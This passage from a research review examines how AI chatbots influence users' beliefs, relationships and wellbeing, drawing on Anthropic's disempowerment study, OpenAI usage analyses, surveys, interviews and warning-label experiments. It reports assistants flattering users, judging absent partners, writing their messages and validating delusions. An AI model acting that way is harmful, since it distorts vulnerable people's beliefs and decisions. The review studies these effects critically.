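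The pattern was more consistent for value judgements. Users asked "am I wrong?" or "is this manipulation?", and Claude judged people it had never heard from, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and sometimes telling users to leave. Users rarely objected. When users were deciding how to act, Claude often wrote complete messages for them. One group of users had it write their romantic texts word for word, including the emojis, and specify how many hours to wait before replying.

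Anthropic stresses that these users gave up their judgement voluntarily, and concludes that reducing sycophancy would not be enough. The users did ask for Claude's verdicts, but a user who asks for an opinion and hears her own repeated hasn't necessarily agreed to that, since she may think Claude reached it independently.

Arguing with the assistant may not help her either. In a later study of a million conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that about 6% sought personal guidance. Among these, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. People also pushed back more often about relationships (21%) than about other subjects (15%). Sharma and colleagues' classifier generally treated pushback as a sign that users were keeping their own judgement. Sometimes it is, but users can't test anything by objecting if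 the assistant simply gives in.

### Why regret is a poor measure of harm

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened. They found signs of reality distortion in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and of action distortion in about 1 in 5,600. These rates are probably underestimates, because people who act on Claude's advice often have no reason to come back and report what happened.

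In the cases of action distortion, people had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude wrote or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some described arguments, rejection or being blocked.

In the cases of reality distortion, people had come to believe in conspiracies, secret surveillance or a romantic interest's hidden feelings. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Some lost money, friendships or their health. Yet most said they still held these beliefs and didn't express regret.

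People regret an action when it conflicts with what they now believe and value. If the woman sends her husband a badly judged text that Claude wrote, she still knows how she normally talks to him, and his reply may show her within minutes that the text was a mistake. But if she leaves him because she has become falsely convinced that he is plotting against her, she will judge her decision by that belief, and leaving will seem right for as long as she holds it. The more completely she has been misled, the less she will regret. A measure of harm based on regrets would therefore count the awkward text but miss the needless end of her marriage.

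The contrast between the two groups partly reflects how the researchers found them. They identified misaligned actions largely by looking for regret, so they would have missed people who sent an out-of-character message and were happy with it. Similarly, someone who stopped believing in a conspiracy might never return to the conversation that had encouraged it. We therefore can't tell from the study what share of misled people feel regret. But it includes people who apparently suffered serious losses and felt no regret, which is enough to show that the absence of regret doesn't rule out harm.

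Regret can also mislead in the other direction. The woman may regret the text to her husband only because he took it badly, even though it might have said exactly what she meant. He could have reacted just as badly to a message her sister had helped her write.

Distorted values should be the hardest to detect through regret, because people would judge the change by the values it had given them. Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases in the main sample, but they had no confirmed example to test that classifier on, so we can conclude very little from this. To find harms that people don't regret, researchers would need an independent check, such as evidence about whether the plot existed or a statement of the person's values from before the conversations.

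### Approval and the preference model

Claude.ai users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which also sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues analysed 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% had a thumbs up. The thumbs-up rate was higher than this average in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three forms of distortion.

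Users' approval was below average in conversations with signs that they had taken actions that didn't fit their values, often because they had expressed regret. Approval was above average in conversations where they had adopted false beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings therefore miss much the same harms as expressions of regret do.

The extra approval doesn't prove that people prefer disempowering replies. Nobody showed these users an alternative, and only some users leave ratings. Overall approval also rose from about 76% to 84% over the period, while disempowerment potential became more common. Flagged conversations therefore came disproportionately from months with higher overall approval, which could explain some of the gap.

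Ratings like these matter most if companies use them in training. The researchers therefore tested a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores replies during training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

1. The researchers had Claude write thousands of conversations ending in a request that invited a disempowering reply, such as a plea to be told what to do. They kept the 360 most likely to produce one.
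2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which of them were disempowering.
3. The researchers drew some of the replies at random and selected the one that the preference model scored highest. The more replies they drew, the more strongly the preference model influenced the selection.

If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, the reply it scored highest would have been disempowering more often when there were more replies to choose from. The share of top-scoring replies that were disempowering barely rose or fell. This model therefore didn't show the bias that users' ratings suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either. If a developer relied on this model alone, an assistant that already gave disempowering replies would probably keep giving them.

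Some of the replies that counted as disempowering seem harmless. In one example, a tired person who had not eaten asked the AI to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to a reply that told them to stop working and eat, and −0.14 to one that offered much the same advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable. Sharma and colleagues also found that the judging model sometimes classified similar replies differently for no apparent reason, so the test is only a rough guide to how the preference model treats serious cases.

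### Is disempowerment becoming more common?

Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but it stayed below 10%. The researchers considered several explanations for the increase.

- *People raised more personal subjects.* They did, but disempowerment potential also became more common within the riskiest subjects, so this can't be the whole explanation.
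- *Different people left ratings.* As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent less feedback about failed tasks such as coding, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.
- *Users disclosed more.* Signs of vulnerability increased sharply, perhaps because people had become more comfortable confiding in Claude.
- *Claude itself changed.* The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 but continued gradually over several months, whereas a new model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

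Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Researchers could isolate the model's contribution by giving the same opening messages to older and newer versions of Claude and comparing the replies. Without that test, the rise is a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that Claude became more disempowering. The rates from December 2025 also may not apply to the models that have since replaced the ones in use then.

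### From conversations to people

The study counted conversations, so it doesn't show how many people were affected. If severe potential for reality distortion occurred in 1 in 1,300 conversations and were spread evenly across users, about a quarter of people who had one conversation with Claude every night would encounter it at least once in a year. If the same few people encountered it repeatedly, the share affected would be far smaller, but their situation would be more serious.

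A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can also miss slow influence, such as an assistant that takes the woman's side a little more each night without any one conversation rating worse than "mild". Transcripts leave out most of her life, too. In the 2026 study, 22% of people who sought guidance mentioned another source of support, such as a friend or a professional. The rest may have had no other support, or no reason to mention it.

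OpenAI's 2025 platform analysis did follow individuals. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection. They concentrated on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day, they added the mode's 1,000 most active users to a group of heavy users and tracked all their later voice conversations. About 6,000 of these users spoke mostly English, and the analysis followed them for up to three months.

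Even most heavy users almost never triggered most of the classifiers. Emotional cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) warns that a platform-wide average could hide such a small group.

Phang and colleagues fitted a trend line to each person's daily share of conversations containing each cue, using only the people with at least 14 days of use, about half the group. Most lines were flat or falling, but a minority rose. This is some evidence against the idea that heavy use generally makes conversations increasingly emotional. However, people entered the group on a day when they used ChatGPT unusually heavily. If a crisis had made them both use it more and talk more emotionally that day, their later conversations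 would tend to become less emotional whatever effect ChatGPT had on them. The researchers also knew too little about people's lives to say whether ChatGPT or outside events had caused the rising trends.

The cues also can't show whether anyone's judgement had changed. Someone may call ChatGPT by a pet name and still judge her marriage soundly, and someone who shows it no affection may adopt its opinion of her husband. The analysis is therefore more informative about attachment than about distorted beliefs. The accompanying 981-person trial didn't test the accuracy of people's beliefs either.

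In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates depend on how the company distinguishes enthusiasm from unhealthy attachment, and it expects them to change as its methods improve. They can't be compared with Anthropic's rate for severe attachment, which uses a different definition and counts conversations rather than people.

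### Who can study the records

Outsiders can't check any of these figures against the original conversations. Both companies have published the instructions they gave their classifiers, so other researchers can apply the same methods to conversations they hold. But the companies decide what to study in their own data, and when. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT until the 2025 research, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Anthropic also uses versions of Claude to judge other versions of Claude, and they may share the same blind spots. If a person confides in ChatGPT one month and Claude the next, neither company sees the whole history.

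Independent researchers can work with fewer people and learn more about each of them. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) analyses individual participants' conversations with companion chatbots. One man repeatedly consulted a chatbot called Psychologist about his changing relationship with a girl he liked, and came to rely on its guidance. A classifier that assessed each request separately might find nothing unusual. Another participant told the AI that they felt sad to be venting to it "because it feels like I have no one else". A study this small can't show how common such experiences are, but researchers who know their participants can ask them later what happened next.

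## Surveys, interviews and case reports from long-term users

Transcripts don't record what happens after people log off, so researchers have also followed users for months and interviewed them about their lives. These users chose their own AI and often used it for longer than any trial has lasted. In both respects, they are more like the woman with the strained marriage than paid participants are. But most of this evidence is self-reported.

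### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that usage did not directly predict loneliness. Even if it had, a single survey could not have shown whether chatbots made people lonelier or lonely people turned to chatbots.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed 2,149 people in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over 12 months, at four-month intervals. Each survey asked how often they had used chatbots socially, for example for company or for advice on life decisions. At any one time, 26% to 30% had done so, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

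In its simplest form, an analysis of such data fits two equations:

later isolation = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier chatbot use

later chatbot use = c × earlier chatbot use + d × earlier isolation

If *b* is positive, then among people who were equally isolated in January, those who used chatbots more tended to be more isolated in May. If *d* is positive, then among people who used chatbots equally in January, those who were more isolated tended to use them more in May. Both can be positive. Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness.

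| Measure | Did it predict later chatbot use? | Did chatbot use predict it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes, more isolated people used chatbots more | Yes, people who used chatbots more became more isolated |
| Social connection (a broader, more stable measure) | Yes, less connected people used chatbots more | No significant link |

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. The single question may have detected a change that the broader measure was too stable to show, or the result may be due to chance, since the analyses were exploratory. Alternatively, people may have come to expect more of their friends, as may have happened in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI.

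Even if one change came before another, it may not have caused it. A husband's slow withdrawal could lead the woman first to confide in an assistant and only months later to feel isolated. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, moves and other major events to reduce this problem, but a gradual withdrawal would not appear on such a list. Also, only 979 people completed all four surveys.

Stable differences between people can also produce a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness when neither affects the other. A shy person, for example, may always be lonelier than others and always use chatbots more. Some models separate these differences from changes within each person, but they can be hard to fit. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study, reports that such a model failed to reach a solution. A simpler model gave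 mixed results. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis in which Dong and colleagues pooled 21 papers and also found links in both directions. Pooling studies makes a link more certain, but if other events in people's lives produced the link in each study, they will also produce it in the pooled average.

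### A year with a companion app

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it.

People who used the AI more intensively at the start tended to use it more intensively a year later, with a difference of one standard deviation at the start predicting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Heavier use at the start also predicted more use for companionship (0.32) and more self-disclosure (0.28), even after the researchers accounted for the starting level of each. This supports the idea that people can drift into confiding in an AI they first used for something else.

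The links with wellbeing were far weaker. Use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later. People who used Character.AI one standard deviation more intensively at follow-up spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent one standard deviation more time with others scored about 0.14 higher on wellbeing. Multiplying these figures gives a wellbeing difference of about 0.02, a tenth of what researchers usually call a small effect.

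The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, which also covered wellbeing and current chatbot use. So although the study lasted a year, it can't show whether chatbots reduced people's contact with others or whether people with less contact turned to chatbots. Most of the 63% who dropped out had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive chatbot use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but only where they had measured them.

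Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, avoided relying on people's memories by analysing what they had written at the time. They identified Reddit users who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything these people had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They then matched 1,984 of them with people who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress. The comparison groups posted about general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants such as Alexa, or about no AI at all. The estimated effect is a difference between two changes:

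effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison users after − before)

The table shows results for the share of posts that software classified as expressing each kind of distress. The units appear to be percentage points, and all the differences are statistically significant.

| Sign of distress | Compared with users of general-purpose assistants | Compared with users of voice assistants | Compared with people who did not post about AI |
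|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

Yuan and colleagues also give relative differences of 63% to 106% for loneliness and 28% to 52% for suicidal thoughts. These sound much larger than the absolute differences, but both can be right if such posts are rare, because a small rise can then double their number.

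Some of the increase may come from where people were posting. Someone who joins a forum about AI companions will probably write more about companionship and the lack of it, even if her feelings have not changed. The researchers also began sampling in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play, so some of the distress may have been grief over that change.

The researchers' interviews with 18 companion users suggest another explanation. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that people often turned to an AI during loneliness, bereavement or a breakup. One man whose girlfriend had died chose a chatbot character who reminded him of her. A death like this could lead someone both to start using a companion and to write more about loneliness afterwards, and matching people on their earlier posts can't remove its effect.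 Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, suggests that AI support "quietly raises the perceived cost of human relationships". The trial of sycophantic AI gives that idea some support, but the analysis of Reddit posts doesn't test it.

### How bonds develop and what people gain

Yuan and colleagues describe three stages in their interviewees' relationships with AI companions. People first experimented out of curiosity or loneliness. They then personalised the companion and relied on it more, and some came to treat it as an irreplaceable confidant whose loss they feared. The researchers adapted these stages from Knapp's model of human relationships, so the interviews illustrate the sequence better than they test it. Interviews with active users also can't establish how many people try a companion and lose interest.

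Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, also included people whose relationships had ended. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25. Some used companion apps, while others had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. Twelve also picked out screenshots of important moments from their chat histories.

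Seven of the 16 had broken up with their AI, and five of them had gone back. Some people left when they no longer needed it, for instance after exams or once they were seeing more of their friends. Others left because the AI forgot things or could not share experiences with them. People often went back because they were lonely. One woman who tried to stay away from her companion for a few days said, "It feels like taking drugs".

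Most participants thought the relationship had improved their wellbeing. A woman with depression and anxiety said she took her medication more reliably because her AI encouraged her. Another woman had learned to tell a boyfriend when she was upset instead of holding it in until she exploded. A third spent a summer practising conversation with a companion, and credited its pep talks for the friends she made when she started college. But that summer she had also stopped calling her existing friends and spent her nights texting the companion.

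Gains and losses could occur in the same person. A 21-year-old who grew up in a family prone to anger said that her Character.AI companion had taught her to recognise her feelings and pause before acting on them, and that she had become more patient when others lashed out. But she said that after months of having her own feelings validated, she had also lost some of her ability to "provide that same comfort" to other people. A questionnaire that combined these changes into one score for social skill might have recorded no change.

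### People who used AI less after learning from it

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle conversations with partners, friends and family. About half thought it had made little or no difference to their relationships, and most of these people wanted to keep using it. The other half thought it had helped, and they tended to use it less over time.

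Some users had learned what they needed. Jimmy, a technician, had asked AI what to do next while courting his girlfriend, and now said "I can handle similar situations on my own". Maggie, a teacher, had noticed that the AI's replies began with empathy, then explained why it understood her, and ended with suggestions. She began to structure her own difficult conversations similarly. Others used AI less because its constant encouragement made them worry about relying on it.

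This is evidence against the idea that useful advice always creates dependence. It also suggests that time spent with an assistant is a poor measure of its value, since the people who benefited most may soon stop using it. But Wan and Hwang did not test interviewees' skills or check how much they used AI, and in the deactivation experiment, ChatGPT records did not support similar reports. Coco, another interviewee, wondered about her new skill at communicating: "if I stop using it, will I still be like that?" She could find out by handling a few difficult conversations without AI help.

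Participants also valued AI as a neutral third party, because friends usually took their side. The AI may not have been neutral, though, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often mistook flattery for fairness. In some cases, other people could correct the AI. When Coco lost her money in a scam, she thought her parents were blaming her. The AI suggested that they were worried, and she later explained to them how she had felt. They responded with understanding, which gave her some evidence about their attitude that did not come from the AI.

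### Delusions and epistemic drift

In the most serious published cases, people developed grandiose or paranoid delusions during long exchanges with chatbots. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) summarises cases in which a chatbot validated, elaborated on or even suggested false beliefs. Many of these beliefs concerned a conscious or all-knowing AI. Some of the people had no recorded history of severe mental illness. The outcomes ranged from social isolation to hospitalisation, suicide and homicide.

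Case reports can show that such things happen, but not how often, or what would have happened without the chatbot. It is also uncertain whether heavy chatbot use is a cause or a symptom. Pollak and colleagues note that signs of mania are common in these cases, and mania can itself keep someone up all night writing to a chatbot. The people affected also seem to be older than most people having a first episode of psychosis. Chatbots might endanger a different group, or doctors and journalists might be more likely to hear about older people's cases.

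An account from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, much milder than the published cases of delusion, illustrates what judging a single case requires.

- *Before the event*: A 22-year-old man confided in a companion on ChatGPT because, he said, his mother was emotionally abusive and he couldn't tell his friends about some family matters. He came to wonder whether he might enter the companion's world after he died.
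- *The event*: One night he was cycling home in tears when he heard a sound, or thought he did. His first thought was that she had come into the real world to look for him. He stopped and searched for a long time before riding on.
- *Afterwards*: He came to see that he had developed "such a real fixation on her". At the time of the interview the relationship was still going on, though he confided in her less because she kept losing track of earlier conversations.

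His account tells us what he remembers and how he now interprets it, but doesn't establish that ChatGPT gave him the idea. An investigator would need the dated messages from before that night to see who first suggested that she could leave the chat. Relatives or a doctor might know whether he had similar experiences before using ChatGPT, and records of his sleep, medication or drug use could point to other causes. The same questions apply to the woman who believed that she was talking to her dead brother.

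The man later recognised that something had gone wrong. That may be harder for someone whose way of forming beliefs has changed. Pollak and colleagues distinguish a *belief shift*, a change of mind about a particular thing, from *epistemic drift*, a lasting change in how someone forms beliefs. If an assistant persuades the woman that her husband is hiding money, her belief has shifted, and a bank statement could reverse it. Epistemic drift would mean that she gradually comes to trust the assistant's interpretation of her husband over anything he says or shows her. She might then dismiss the bank statement, or ask the assistant what it really means.

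Bayesian models of delusional spiralling explain how someone can form false beliefs while following fixed rules for weighing evidence, whereas in epistemic drift the rules change. Pollak and colleagues suggest that an AI's memory, warmth and persona could each increase the weight users give to what it tells them. Researchers could test this by asking people every few months how strongly they would believe the same claim if it came from a friend, a doctor or their assistant.

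Pollak and colleagues see the clinical cases as the extreme end of an effect that many other people experience mildly. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, give more weight to individual vulnerability. They propose that heavy chatbot use can resemble a behavioural addiction and destabilise people already at risk of psychosis. If Pollak and colleagues are right, surveys of ordinary users should find small changes in many people's standards of evidence, whereas if vulnerability explains most of the harm, the changes should be concentrated in a few people. Neither paper provides the data to decide between these explanations, and both processes could occur.

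### Are long-term users addicted or attached?

People who use AI companions often describe themselves as addicted, but psychologists use the word more strictly. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review of 12 studies, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues. They conclude that people can form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

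In attachment theory, a bond counts as attachment if it serves four functions:

- The person wants to stay close to the other.
- She turns to the other for comfort when distressed.
- The other's support gives her the confidence to explore the world.
- Separation distresses her.

The signs of problematic AI use are losing control of the habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life or continuing despite real harm. Liking an AI, using it often or turning to it to calm down isn't a problem by itself. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic, relies on his AI companions during meltdowns, and talking to them helps him calm down and rejoin his family after about 20 minutes.

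Other participants came closer to the criteria. One woman skipped classes and stopped studying for exams in order to chat, which suggests the habit was displacing other parts of her life. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes similar evidence from an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments. Many users reported that a chatbot dominated their thoughts, and some had failed to quit. Like other studies of Reddit posts, however, the analysis can't show how common these symptoms are.

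Much of the dispute comes from researchers using the same words for different things. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites a definition of generative AI addiction that combines excessive attachment with difficulty stopping. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, reports on a paper that lists "addiction-like attachment" among chatbots' harms. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that some questionnaires measure craving and withdrawal in ways that may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A programmer who struggles to work without ChatGPT could then score much like someone who depends on it emotionally.

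The sceptical review also has weaknesses. The researchers lost the records of their original search and do not claim to have found every relevant study. They covered work only up to 2025, which excludes this year's surveys and interviews. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reached a compatible conclusion from a larger set of papers, but it also lacks a complete search history. Yan rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. With studies this weak, the failure to demonstrate addiction does not show that it is absent.

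The diagnosis also matters less for judging an AI's influence than for deciding on treatment. The assistant could have changed what the woman believes about her husband even if she kept her job, slept well and could stop using it whenever she liked, and so met none of the criteria for addiction.

### The witness may have changed

Some of what long-term users report is fairly easy to trust, such as whether they skipped classes or went back to an AI after leaving it. Their opinions about how they have changed are harder to interpret. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 19-year-old man, treats Grok as a perfect model and compares people with it. He now notices their faults at once, and believes this helps him "judge people better". He would feel that his judgement had improved whether he had learned to recognise bad company or had adopted a standard that no person can meet.

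Another man stopped taking his anxiety medication and ended therapy after his AI companion helped him manage stress. He says the relationship has been very good for him, and it may have been. A clinician who had assessed him before and after could say whether his anxiety had fallen or he had only become more confident about coping with it.

Users can also be too hard on themselves. Several participants felt ashamed of loving an AI, and one had watched videos mocking people like her. Someone who has come to share that contempt may call an ordinary comfort an addiction. The woman who blamed her companion for making her worse at comforting others might be right, or she might only have become more aware of a difficulty she already had.

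Some participants recognised the problem. One said she didn't know whether her companion's reassurance was "the right answer or just the answer I wanted to hear". She couldn't find out by rereading the chat. Other people in a user's life can sometimes supply the missing evidence, although they have their own interests and blind spots. A 23-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. She called him "probably the biggest victim", but didn't think it was a big problem. Chen and Hiniker interviewed only users, so the study doesn't include her boyfriend's view.

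## Tests of warnings, training and reflective habits

People who can't easily see how an AI has changed them might do better if someone told them in advance what to look for. Warning labels and lessons about AI are meant to do this, but they give people far less information about a chatbot's strategy than the informed user has in the formal models of sycophancy.

### Warning labels on a sycophantic AI

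*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. The researchers had told the AI, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. They randomly assigned each person to see either no label or one of three labels, which stayed above the chat throughout.

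- *AI label*: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- *Sycophancy label*: a warning that the chatbot may agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong.
- *Impact label*: the same warning, plus a statement that this has harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

The table gives effect sizes compared with no label. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant.

| What people rated after the chat | AI label | Sycophancy label | Impact label |
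|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | No significant effect | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | No significant effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | No significant effect | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | No significant effect | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
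| Having been in the right | (−0.05) | (−0.08) | (−0.09) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | (+0.03) | (+0.06) | (−0.01) |

The two explicit labels made people think less of the AI, but did not reliably make them less sure they had been in the right or more willing to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give a false sense of protection.

The labels had small effects on opinions of the AI and only slightly smaller ones, in the hoped-for direction, on feeling in the right. The uncertainty ranges for the two explicit labels reach −0.19 and −0.20 standard deviations, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. But a standard deviation on a seven-point scale is usually one to two points, so even the larger figure would be less than half a point. Cheng and colleagues had found a full-point gap between people who talked to an endorsing AI and those who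 talked to a critical one. The labels therefore probably left most of the flattery's influence in place.

### Three possible reasons

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a label changes how people assess an AI when they stop to think about it, while flattery works by making them feel understood. The ratings fit this explanation, since no label made people feel less understood. Their earlier finding that people who preferred a sycophantic AI valued feeling understood more than useful advice also fits. Flattery from other people can also influence someone who knows it is insincere.

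People may also have thought the warning applied to somebody else. Psychologists call this the third-person effect: people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. The effect could also explain why disclaimers didn't change what writers did with paragraphs an AI had drafted for them. Researchers could test this explanation by making the warning personal, for example by telling a user that the AI has agreed with all six things she has said so far.

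The third suggestion is that a label makes people feel they understand the AI, so they rely on it more. This explanation fits the results least well, because people who saw the explicit labels trusted the AI less and were less inclined to return. One of the two studies that Ibrahim and colleagues cite for the idea is also evidence against it. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) found that students who had read about how ChatGPT works followed its advice less often.

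### A warning that reduced political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had more success with a warning about AIs that argue with people. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans gave their views on a political topic, talked to an AI for at least three exchanges and then gave their views again. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first experiment, and Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 topics in the second. The researchers told the AI to argue against each person's position, or for a random side if the person was near the middle.

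Before the conversation, some participants read that language models can sound confident without being balanced and may emphasise one side of an issue, and that developers or users can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the AI would take.

On a 100-point scale, the general warning reduced the change in people's views by 1.8 points in the first experiment and 3.2 points in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which side the AI would take had a similar effect, reducing the change by 3.5 points. Orchinik and Rand pooled the results and estimated that warnings reduced the change by 48.1%, with an uncertainty range of 36.8% to 59.5%. People's trust in AI generally did not fall significantly.

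The size of the reduction depends on how the researchers average it. People who saw no warning moved 8.4 points on average, and warnings reduced this by a pooled 2.1 points, or about a quarter. The 48.1% comes from calculating a percentage reduction for each topic and warning, then combining the percentages. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. This should affect people who did and didn't see a warning equally, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them.

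### Why the two results differ

When people distrust an AI, they tend to fall back on their own view. Someone who distrusts an AI that attacks her opinion on housing can therefore keep that opinion. But if the AI takes her side in a quarrel, distrusting it gives her no new reason to doubt her side. To correct for the flattery, she would have to work out what a fair listener would have said, and a label doesn't include that information.

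The experiments also concerned different kinds of belief. Whether a city needs denser housing is a question about the world, while whether someone behaved badly affects how she sees herself, so she may not want to question an AI that reassures her. But this difference probably doesn't explain everything. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a study by Marvel and Ju, *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), which tested warning labels in political discussions. The labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused, though they should have if warnings work because the subject is political. This result suggests that agreement is harder to resist than argument, even on the same kind of subject.

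The wording of a warning may also matter. Orchinik and Rand described AI as possibly having motives, while the sycophancy label described a tendency to agree. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on a writing assistant after reading that an AI may hold values. People might guard more against an agenda than against a flaw, but nobody has compared the two kinds of warning directly.

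The results may also be closer than they appear, because one team reports a percentage and the other reports standard deviations. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points, which would be typical, a reduction of 2.1 points is an effect size of about 0.1. Ibrahim and colleagues estimated effects of 0.08 and 0.09 on how strongly people felt they were in the right. Orchinik and Rand could detect such a small effect partly because they had asked for people's views beforehand. Ibrahim and colleagues asked only afterwards, and everyone in their experiment talked to a sycophantic AI, so they couldn't calculate what share of its influence the labels removed. A better test would ask people about their conflict before and after the chat, and give some of them a neutral AI. Both teams measured the effects straight after one conversation, so neither can say whether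 a warning still works after many conversations.

### Can training teach people when to trust an AI?

Lessons can explain more than a label can, but they may simply make people trust AI less. Puppart and Aru had 19 Estonian students in their last year of school spend about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. Another 17 students read only a short introduction. Everyone then saw eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

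| ChatGPT's answer | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, but the student accepted it | 49% | 56% |
| Right, but the student rejected it | 37% | 19% |

Only the difference in rejecting right answers was statistically significant (effect size 0.78). On average across both kinds of puzzle, students who had read the full text decided correctly about 57% of the time, compared with about 63% for the others.

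Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known ChatGPT's limitations, or that learning about them doesn't change people's habits. Another plausible explanation is that the text made students distrust ChatGPT in general. Puppart and Aru doubt this because students should then have accepted fewer wrong answers too. But acceptance of wrong answers did fall by seven points, and with 36 students the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects. Students who took longer to decide were also more likely to reject ChatGPT's answers, whether right or wrong.

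*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, TRR 318's summary of an image-classification study by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, reports a similar result. Urging people to be sceptical of an increasingly unreliable AI tended to make their performance worse. Distrusting everything her assistant said about her husband would not help the woman with the strained marriage either, because she would also dismiss it when it rightly pointed out that she had been unfair to him.

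Practice seems more promising than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. In the workshop, pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, and revised it if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. They could use suggested prompts, half of which left out important information.

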